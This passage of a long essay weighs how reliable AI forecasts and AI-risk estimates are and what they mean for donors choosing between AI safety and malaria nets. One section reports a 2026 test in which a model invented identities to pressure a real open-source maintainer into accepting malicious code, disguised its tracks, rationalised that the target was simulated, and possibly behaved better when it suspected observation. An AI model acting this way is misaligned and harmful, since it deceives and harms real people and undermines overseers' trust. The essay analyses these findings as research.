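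Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, eighteen years before a reactor first produced electricity. Muehlhauser thought that Wright had looked closely at the difficulties, seen no way past them, and mistaken his own ignorance for evidence that flight was far away.

Learning that AI forecasts are unreliable should widen a forecaster's range, not just move it later. Suppose someone expects human-level AI in 40 years and is 80% sure that it will take between 30 and 50, with the remaining 20% split evenly between earlier and later dates. She then learns that people who make such guesses are usually wrong. If she moves her estimate to 80 years, with a range of 70 to 90, she is claiming to know just as much as before. A range of 10 to 100 years might better reflect her uncertainty.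 It allows for a much longer wait, but it also puts a 10% chance on the next ten years, which she had treated as nearly impossible. Anyone who needs time to prepare will care more about that 10% than about the extra decades at the other end.

One reader asked how Muehlhauser could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that had come true. He agreed and withdrew the accusation, since he did not know how the scientists' other predictions had turned out, but he still accused them of inconsistency. Others complained that he had cherry-picked his examples, and one noted that there are still no affordable flying cars. Pessimism is sometimes justified. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion, and they know enough about propulsion to be nearly as sure that nobody will soon travel close to the speed of light. They know the obstacle in those cases, whereas in 2012 nobody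 knew what was missing from AI or how hard it would be to find.

Armstrong and Sotala had made a similar distinction between "grind", meaning progress that mostly takes work and money, and "insight", which needs new ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would solve such a problem.

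### Forecasts that progress overtook

The clearest evidence of excessive pessimism comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people who had excelled at predicting world events. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another.

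By 2025, 38 of those questions had answers, and four of them were about what AI could do. Three concerned performance on the tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. This happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

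| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, superforecasters much more than specialists. Both expected too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

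The four outcomes were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as likely under the specialists' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. The questions weren't independent, because a single advance in language models can raise all four scores, so multiplying these ratios to get a combined factor of about 65 would overstate the specialists' advantage. If the superforecasters made one mistake about the general pace of AI, the table contains little more than one test, and the advantage is closer to a factor of three.

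Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with people at the institute, reports that some experts see the forecasting misses from 2022 to 2026 as a single mistake. Even a good forecaster is sometimes wrong, and because AI's abilities rise together, many missed questions may reflect one piece of bad luck. Others suspect that the superforecasters' usual method, starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting slightly, does badly on AI. People with one big idea, such as that larger models trained on more data keep getting better, have done well. Tetlock found the reverse in politics. I would give the single-mistake explanation less weight each year, because the forecasters saw the earlier surprises and were still too slow afterwards.

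Mathematics is a good example. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for an AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Experts on a standing panel were more hopeful, and their median chance of an AI solving or substantially helping to solve such a problem by 2040 was 60% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or higher, and a quarter at about 30% or lower (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that September.

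Todd, whose quiz about social programmes Hurford had used, also graded his own predictions. In 2025 he joined the standing panel and predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. Most of the panel expected a lower score. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had predicted for 2030. Todd attributes his error partly to being unsure whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, so he predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread gains at low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

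AI companies' revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters were right, however, that AI would not have had large effects on national income or employment by now. So a forecaster can greatly underestimate what AI can do and still be right about how quickly it changes the economy.

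### Surveys whose dates moved earlier

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the fourth survey, reports the predicted dates.

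| Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the predicted date for AI moved nineteen years earlier. If predictions had always put AI the same number of years away, the date would have moved eight years later. However, the latest prediction is 18 years away, which is within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found many earlier predictions.

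The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When the 2024 survey asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, though such machines could presumably do every job as well. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited responded, and the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. The dates are best read as a record of changing opinion, because it is too early to tell whether they are right and the researchers may have moved them too far.

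The Forecasting Research Institute now puts similar questions to a standing panel every month. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system would have to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the paid work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that happened at all, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters, who had been the more sceptical group in 2022, said 2047.

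An AI model nearly reached the level predicted in one of that wave's shorter-range forecasts before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the hours a skilled human would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

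### Forecasts that came too soon

Some recent forecasts were too optimistic, mostly those by well-known people who named an early date. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent. By September 2026 it had settled five and found only one correct, the forecast of an olympiad gold medal by 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

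A list of the most attention-grabbing forecasts was always likely to include many misses. Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding that what they promised within six months usually arrived within six to eighteen months. Both assessments can be right. Someone who relied on a promise for December 2025 had reason to complain, but a year's delay matters little to a donor deciding whether to prepare for such systems this decade.

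*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, was widely considered extreme. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period, although it expected events too soon. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

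Ordinary one-year predictions have had mixed results. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, grades its own predictions. Of the 59 in its 2018 to 2024 editions, 31 came true, 8 came partly true and 20 failed. Many were about unlikely events, such as a particular company deal collapsing, so getting about half right is a decent score if the grading was fair.

People who warn about AI have also made predictions that failed. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued against deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and probably the best-known pessimist about AI. Around 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably destroy humanity. In 2001, he expected his institute to build an AI beyond human level by about 2010. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was only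 about twenty at the time and had long since disowned those views, and that Garfinkel had listed his failures without also listing his successes.

Yudkowsky does have at least one checkable success. In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, a more moderate safety researcher, he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, while Christiano settled on about 8%. That is only one question, and neither thought a gold medal was likely. I think the nanotechnology forecast still matters because it resembles his present warning. In both he expected a new technology to destroy humanity, whereas his olympiad forecast was only about AI's abilities.

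### Forecasts of catastrophe

Researchers have scored many forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but hardly any of whether it will cause a disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of that risk ranging from under 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Some of these estimates are for extinction and others for a permanent loss of human control. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of either outcome, up from 5% a year earlier.

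Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, as the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported in September. Hinton thought 10% was not unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

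Waiting won't settle the matter quickly. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and an observer considers them equally credible. If humanity survives the decade, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. The observer's confidence in the first should then be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) = 47%

After ten years without a catastrophe, confidence in the forecaster has dropped by three percentage points. If the forecaster had said a catastrophe was 95% likely in that time, confidence would have fallen from 50% to about 5%. But the most extreme pessimists usually don't name a date. Yudkowsky claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and that claim will remain untested until somebody does.

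Forecasts of smaller disasters could be tested sooner. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They thought that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continued. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the deadline as 2030. The forecast sounds like Hubinger's but covers very different events, since the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so AI could conceivably pass the financial threshold without killing anyone.

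The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed the standing panel in May and June, used a much higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 10% if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The panel also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and if so, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, which can at least be scored once that date passes.

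### From capability to catastrophe

The specialists in the 2022 tournament expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and were closer to the truth. They also gave a higher probability of extinction from AI, 3% compared with the superforecasters' 0.4%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Their more accurate forecasts of progress might seem to support their greater worry as well.

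The tournament's own data do not support that step. Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about AI or any other long-term risk. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because the participants were all good forecasters and differed little in accuracy, which makes any link hard to detect. The short-range questions also covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone could have been excellent on AI and mediocre overall.

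Splitting a forecast of catastrophe into two parts makes it clearer what the capability results can tell us:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe if there is very capable AI)

The benchmark results bear mainly on the first part. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.4% by giving very capable AI a 50% chance this century and catastrophe a 0.8% chance if it came. If the forecaster became certain that such AI was coming, the total would rise to 0.8%, still well below the specialists' 3%. Most of the disagreement would then be about whether very capable AI would turn on people or escape their control, and whether anyone would stop it in time. A test of competition mathematics provides very little evidence about that. Faster progress could affect the second part too, by leaving less time to prepare. The standing panel's experts evidently think the pace matters, since they put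 the risk by 2100 five times higher with rapid progress than with slow.

Correctly predicting AI's abilities is some evidence that a person understands the technology, and a good reason to accept their view of how soon powerful systems will exist. I think it is only weak evidence that they are right about whether those systems will kill everyone. Likewise, a sceptic's good record of predicting geopolitics does not prove that the danger is small.

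Researchers have only begun to test the counterfactual forecasts that a donor needs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), they did significantly worse. Even a good answer to a conditional question may not show what effect an action would have. For instance, a party may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, in which case its win did not cause the bad economy that follows. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game similar to Civilization, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure the effect that the forecaster was trying to predict.

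## How much of the case for AI safety depends on the far future?

The usual case for AI safety has five steps, and only the last depends on a prediction about the far future. Hurford, however, put AI safety among the causes that depend on such predictions.

1. People will build very capable AI systems.
2. Some of these systems will pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
3. This could end in a catastrophe, in which most people die or humanity permanently loses control of its future.
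4. Work done now lowers the chance of that.
5. The loss would include the generations who would otherwise have lived.

The first four steps are about the next few decades. People have sometimes made accurate predictions that far ahead, but there can still be very little evidence for a claim about 2040.

The evidence is best for the first step. Researchers can measure how AI performs on tests and at work, and it has mostly exceeded forecasts. From this trend they infer that AI will soon match skilled people at most tasks. The claim that any system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it is still conjecture. Some sceptics have changed their views slightly on this step. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did. In September 2026, they admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such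 as hacking (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*).

### The July 2026 test

When Hurford wrote in 2013, the evidence for the second step came mostly from thought experiments and from simple programs that found silly ways to score points. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since recorded a much more serious case.

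UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge that the institute gave seven models on simulated networks in July 2026. To test the limits of what the models could do, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

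In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish the challenge, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt had led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But it also misbehaved in some runs without that fault.

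Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated responses so that nobody could get hurt. They stopped the run just before the model submitted its code, then edited the summary of earlier work that it relied on to continue, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still went on attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section instructing it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

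The model often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was part of the simulation. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. It took this to mean that the maintainer was an AI, but many human programmers keep such files. Every plainly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue, and they regard this as a form of motivated reasoning.

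They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether Mythos 5 was unusual. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
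| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Mythos 5 was the worst of them but not the only one. Anthropic's own replays gave similar results. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

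These results show that the second step has been observed, at least in a mild form. A model pursued its task by means that its makers and testers did not want, and continued despite having information that indicated it should not. The results provide much less evidence about extinction. As far as anyone can tell, the model's behaviour was aimed at solving a puzzle, and it showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The July incident scores low on both. It troubled a few people, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert, although the behaviour had by then gone on for up to three days.

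Such cases also seem to be rare. After four earlier incidents in its own testing, Anthropic filtered its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the filter selected. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad, though this result calls for some caution because a Claude model was checking other Claude models. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no case of it. Misbehaviour also does not simply grow with ability. When UK AISI measured how often models tried to cheat on its hacking tests, every model sometimes tried, but the more capable models did not try more often.

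How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how surprising the incident would be if AI were safe. Suppose someone put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% before the incident. She thinks an incident like this was 90% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 60% likely if not, since she expects clumsy overreach from any new technology. Her estimate should then rise to about 7%.

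### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

Instrumental convergence is the idea that usually connects the second step to the third. Whatever an agent wants, it is more likely to get it if it has resources and nobody can switch it off. Agents with very different goals might therefore all seek power, and AI systems might seek it at humanity's expense.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore do anything to get it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity, and that they would accept this outcome. Thorstad thinks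 the leading arguments fail to show this.

The informal argument starts from mistakes in training. A program whose reward depended on seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, whereas a language model understands what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

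The formal argument is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They imagine an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward R in each. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across all the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, the theorem is that a state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

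A small case shows why this matters for switching an AI off. An agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two places. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so in the other four the agent does better by staying on. With 99 places to settle, shutdown would be the best outcome in only 1% of the possible assignments. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of everyone else.

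The first of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which is different from wanting to disempower humanity. An agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in the theorem's technical sense.

He also thinks the danger would be easy to remove if the theorem were a good guide to how agents behave. Engineers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. If that sounds absurd because any intelligent agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown, then counting options is a poor way to predict behaviour.

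Thorstad's last objection is the most damaging. We learn little about an agent's actual values by shuffling them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he was close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do increases the number of shufflings that would make him wicked, but it does not make him any more dangerous. AI training likewise does not assign values at random.

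Thorstad's own evidence about what values training does produce now looks weaker. GPT-4o's refusal in the tumour example shows what a model says in conversation, which is weak evidence about what a model will do several hundred steps into a difficult task. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, six of seven models frequently continued an attack that they agreed, when asked, would hurt a real person.

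The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, describing models that get around their restrictions to finish a task as showing early forms of instrumental convergence. This has some merit, since Mythos 5 sought accounts and access because they were useful. But it sought them for one puzzle, and Thorstad can reasonably say that breaking rules for such a limited purpose does not show a tendency to seek power over the world.

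Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, but the case for worry may need only some of them to do so, if one sufficiently capable system could cause the damage and the rest could not prevent it. A donor also does not need proof, and showing that an argument fails to establish its conclusion does not settle how probable the conclusion is.

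### Multiplying the steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to calculate that probability. His 2021 report broke the risk before 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable AI that plans and acts is feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
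| People have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

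In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. That estimate is a product of several probabilities, so small changes to them can double it. Raising both of the 40% probabilities to 57% is enough, and few people could say with confidence which of those numbers better describes their own opinion.

Treating the first two claims as certain raises the total only to 9.9%. The July incident is relevant to the third and fourth claims, but it caused none of the trillion dollars of damage used as the threshold.

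Critics often object to such arguments simply because they have many steps. If an argument has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten hold is about 35%, so the conclusion is more likely false than true. People tend to overlook this because they judge a story by how plausible each part sounds and don't multiply the probabilities.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and estimate too low a probability. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the example to argue that one can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages. This happens partly because people hesitate to give any stage a probability as high as 98%. They also forget to estimate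 each stage's probability as if the earlier stages had already happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

If ten claims are each 90% likely on their own, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how they are connected. It is 35% if the claims are independent, or if each 90% already assumes that the earlier claims are true. Carlsmith meant each of his probabilities to assume the earlier claims, so multiplying them is legitimate, but nobody can check how well he imagined those claims being true. His list also covers only one route to disaster and leaves out people using AI to seize power or kill others.

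Pessimists about AI don't rely on much longer arguments than optimists do. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. Pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on 5.85 premises on average, and optimistic ones on 5.47. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 54% for the pessimistic conclusions and 56% for the optimistic ones. This is only a rough comparison, because the premises include definitions and values, but it suggests that discounting longer arguments would affect both sides about equally. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and hardly at all about present facts.

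Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects to the multiplication for a different reason: each probability may be uncertain by several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of catastrophe at about 1.6%, and thinks we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%. Even if he is right, these figures may mislead a donor, because an expected-value calculation uses the average risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the average is about 10%, even though there is an even chance that the world is fairly safe.

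### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no such figures should be a basis for policy. An estimate can come from past cases, as when an insurer looks up the accidents of similar drivers, or from theory, as when astronomers combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a huge one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither is available for extinction by AI, which leaves only personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists spent months trying to persuade one another, and the middle half of them still gave answers from 0.25% to 12%.

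A good track record doesn't validate these judgements either, because a forecaster can have an excellent record while exaggerating rare dangers ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict many events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always states the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, so she would call a one-in-a-million risk 1%. The two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. The expected gap between their Brier scores is around a millionth, far smaller than the differences that luck produces. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better, or about a hundred million under a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

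They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and then spend their days with others who agree. They think a government that wants to restrict AI based on such estimates owes the public a better justification.

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, pointed out in reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor make estimates too, in vaguer words, when they discuss the possibility that the risk is "negligible". Numbers also make changes in opinion visible. Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident denials. The invasion began on 24 February. The example shows that numbers can be useful where evidence keeps arriving. It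 is weaker support for putting numbers on extinction, because wars have precedents and we can find out whether a forecast of war was right.

Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a better objection. The essay claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Similarly, a track record can't vindicate a forecaster who puts the risk at one in a million any more than one who puts it at 1%.

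Narayanan and Kapoor aimed their argument at governments and allowed that forecasts might help private decision-makers. A donor, who does not have to justify her choice to every reasonable citizen, must still act on some estimate, even if she never writes it down. Their essay gives her good reason not to trust that estimate very much.

### The people now alive

Many people who work on AI safety say their case doesn't depend on future generations, because AI might kill everyone alive within a few decades. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of this at more than 10% within ten years, an estimate that *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) quotes and disputes. With 8.3 billion people alive today, even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify spending vastly more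 on prevention and considering a halt to AI development. This is why they stress that nobody can support the 1% figure.

Leaving out future generations, however, reverses the comparison with malaria nets. The first section's calculation counted everyone who might ever live, which made $10,000 of research worth 100,000 lives. If we count only people alive today, the research is worth 0.83 lives, fewer than the four that the same money would save through nets.

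The made-up figure may be too low. A billion dollars spent on nets would save 400,000 people, if the cost per life stayed the same. To match that, counting only people now alive, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points. How hard that is depends on the size of the risk.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Share of it that $1 billion must remove to match the nets |
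|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 48% |
| 0.001% | impossible |

If the risk is 10% or 1%, AI safety would look good even to a donor who doesn't care about the far future. If it is 0.01%, AI safety would look good to her only if she believed that a billion dollars could halve the risk. Bed nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so a fair comparison, which would count years of life, would favor AI safety somewhat less.

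This defence answers the objection that nobody can predict the far future, but it makes the argument more sensitive to the probability of disaster. If the risk were a thousand times lower than estimated, 0.001% instead of 1%, someone who counts 10^15 future people could still prefer AI safety, but someone who counts only people alive today could not. Narayanan and Kapoor say no track record can settle a difference of this kind.

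It also doesn't help with the fourth step, because there is still no good measurement of what an extra dollar does. The table of attack rates doesn't clearly show that safety work succeeds. Anthropic's rate fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. The researchers cannot say how much of the fall comes from better values and how much from better behaviour under observation. If specialists with full access to the models' reasoning cannot separate the two for one kind of misconduct, a donor has little hope of measuring a grant's effect on the risk of extinction.

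People who agree that the problem is urgent disagree about what to fund. Kapoor and Narayanan think that extra money now does more good in control, meaning monitoring and restrictions from outside the model, than in alignment, meaning changes to the model itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control can be enough without alignment. The incidents of 2026 give control some support. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. The preference for control is still an opinion about priorities, and monitoring may matter less for a system clever enough to evade it.

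It is also hard to estimate what would happen without the donation. For asteroids, one can estimate the danger if nobody intervenes. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that AI has no such baseline, because companies that want to sell AI already do some safety work to make it do what customers ask. A grant might add to that work or pay for something the company would have done anyway.

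Safety work can also cause harm. The July attack on a real software project happened during a safety test, because the testers had switched off the filters, opened the internet connection and set up no monitoring designed to catch that kind of behaviour. The damage was slight and the institute learned a great deal, so the test may well have been worth it. But a grant to run more tests like it would have risked harm that nobody had budgeted for.

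## How should weak evidence shrink an estimate?

A donor who can't measure a grant's effects can still make a rough estimate and then lower it. Holden Karnofsky set out a way to decide how much to lower it in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that a very high estimate is probably too high even if it is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

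Toby Ord, a philosopher at the donors' group Giving What We Can, replied with a simple example. If someone scores 150 on an IQ test, we should expect a lower score on a second test, because people whose true level is 150 are rare, and many more of those who score 150 are slightly below that level and had a good day.

Karnofsky's example was a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the old one. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, builds this caution into its scores by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

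### The formula

Statisticians call the belief someone holds before seeing an estimate a prior. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with centre m and spread s, so that about two thirds of projects lie within s of m. An estimate x arrives with a typical error of e. The best combined guess is an average of m and x in which each counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance (the square of its spread):

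combined guess = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

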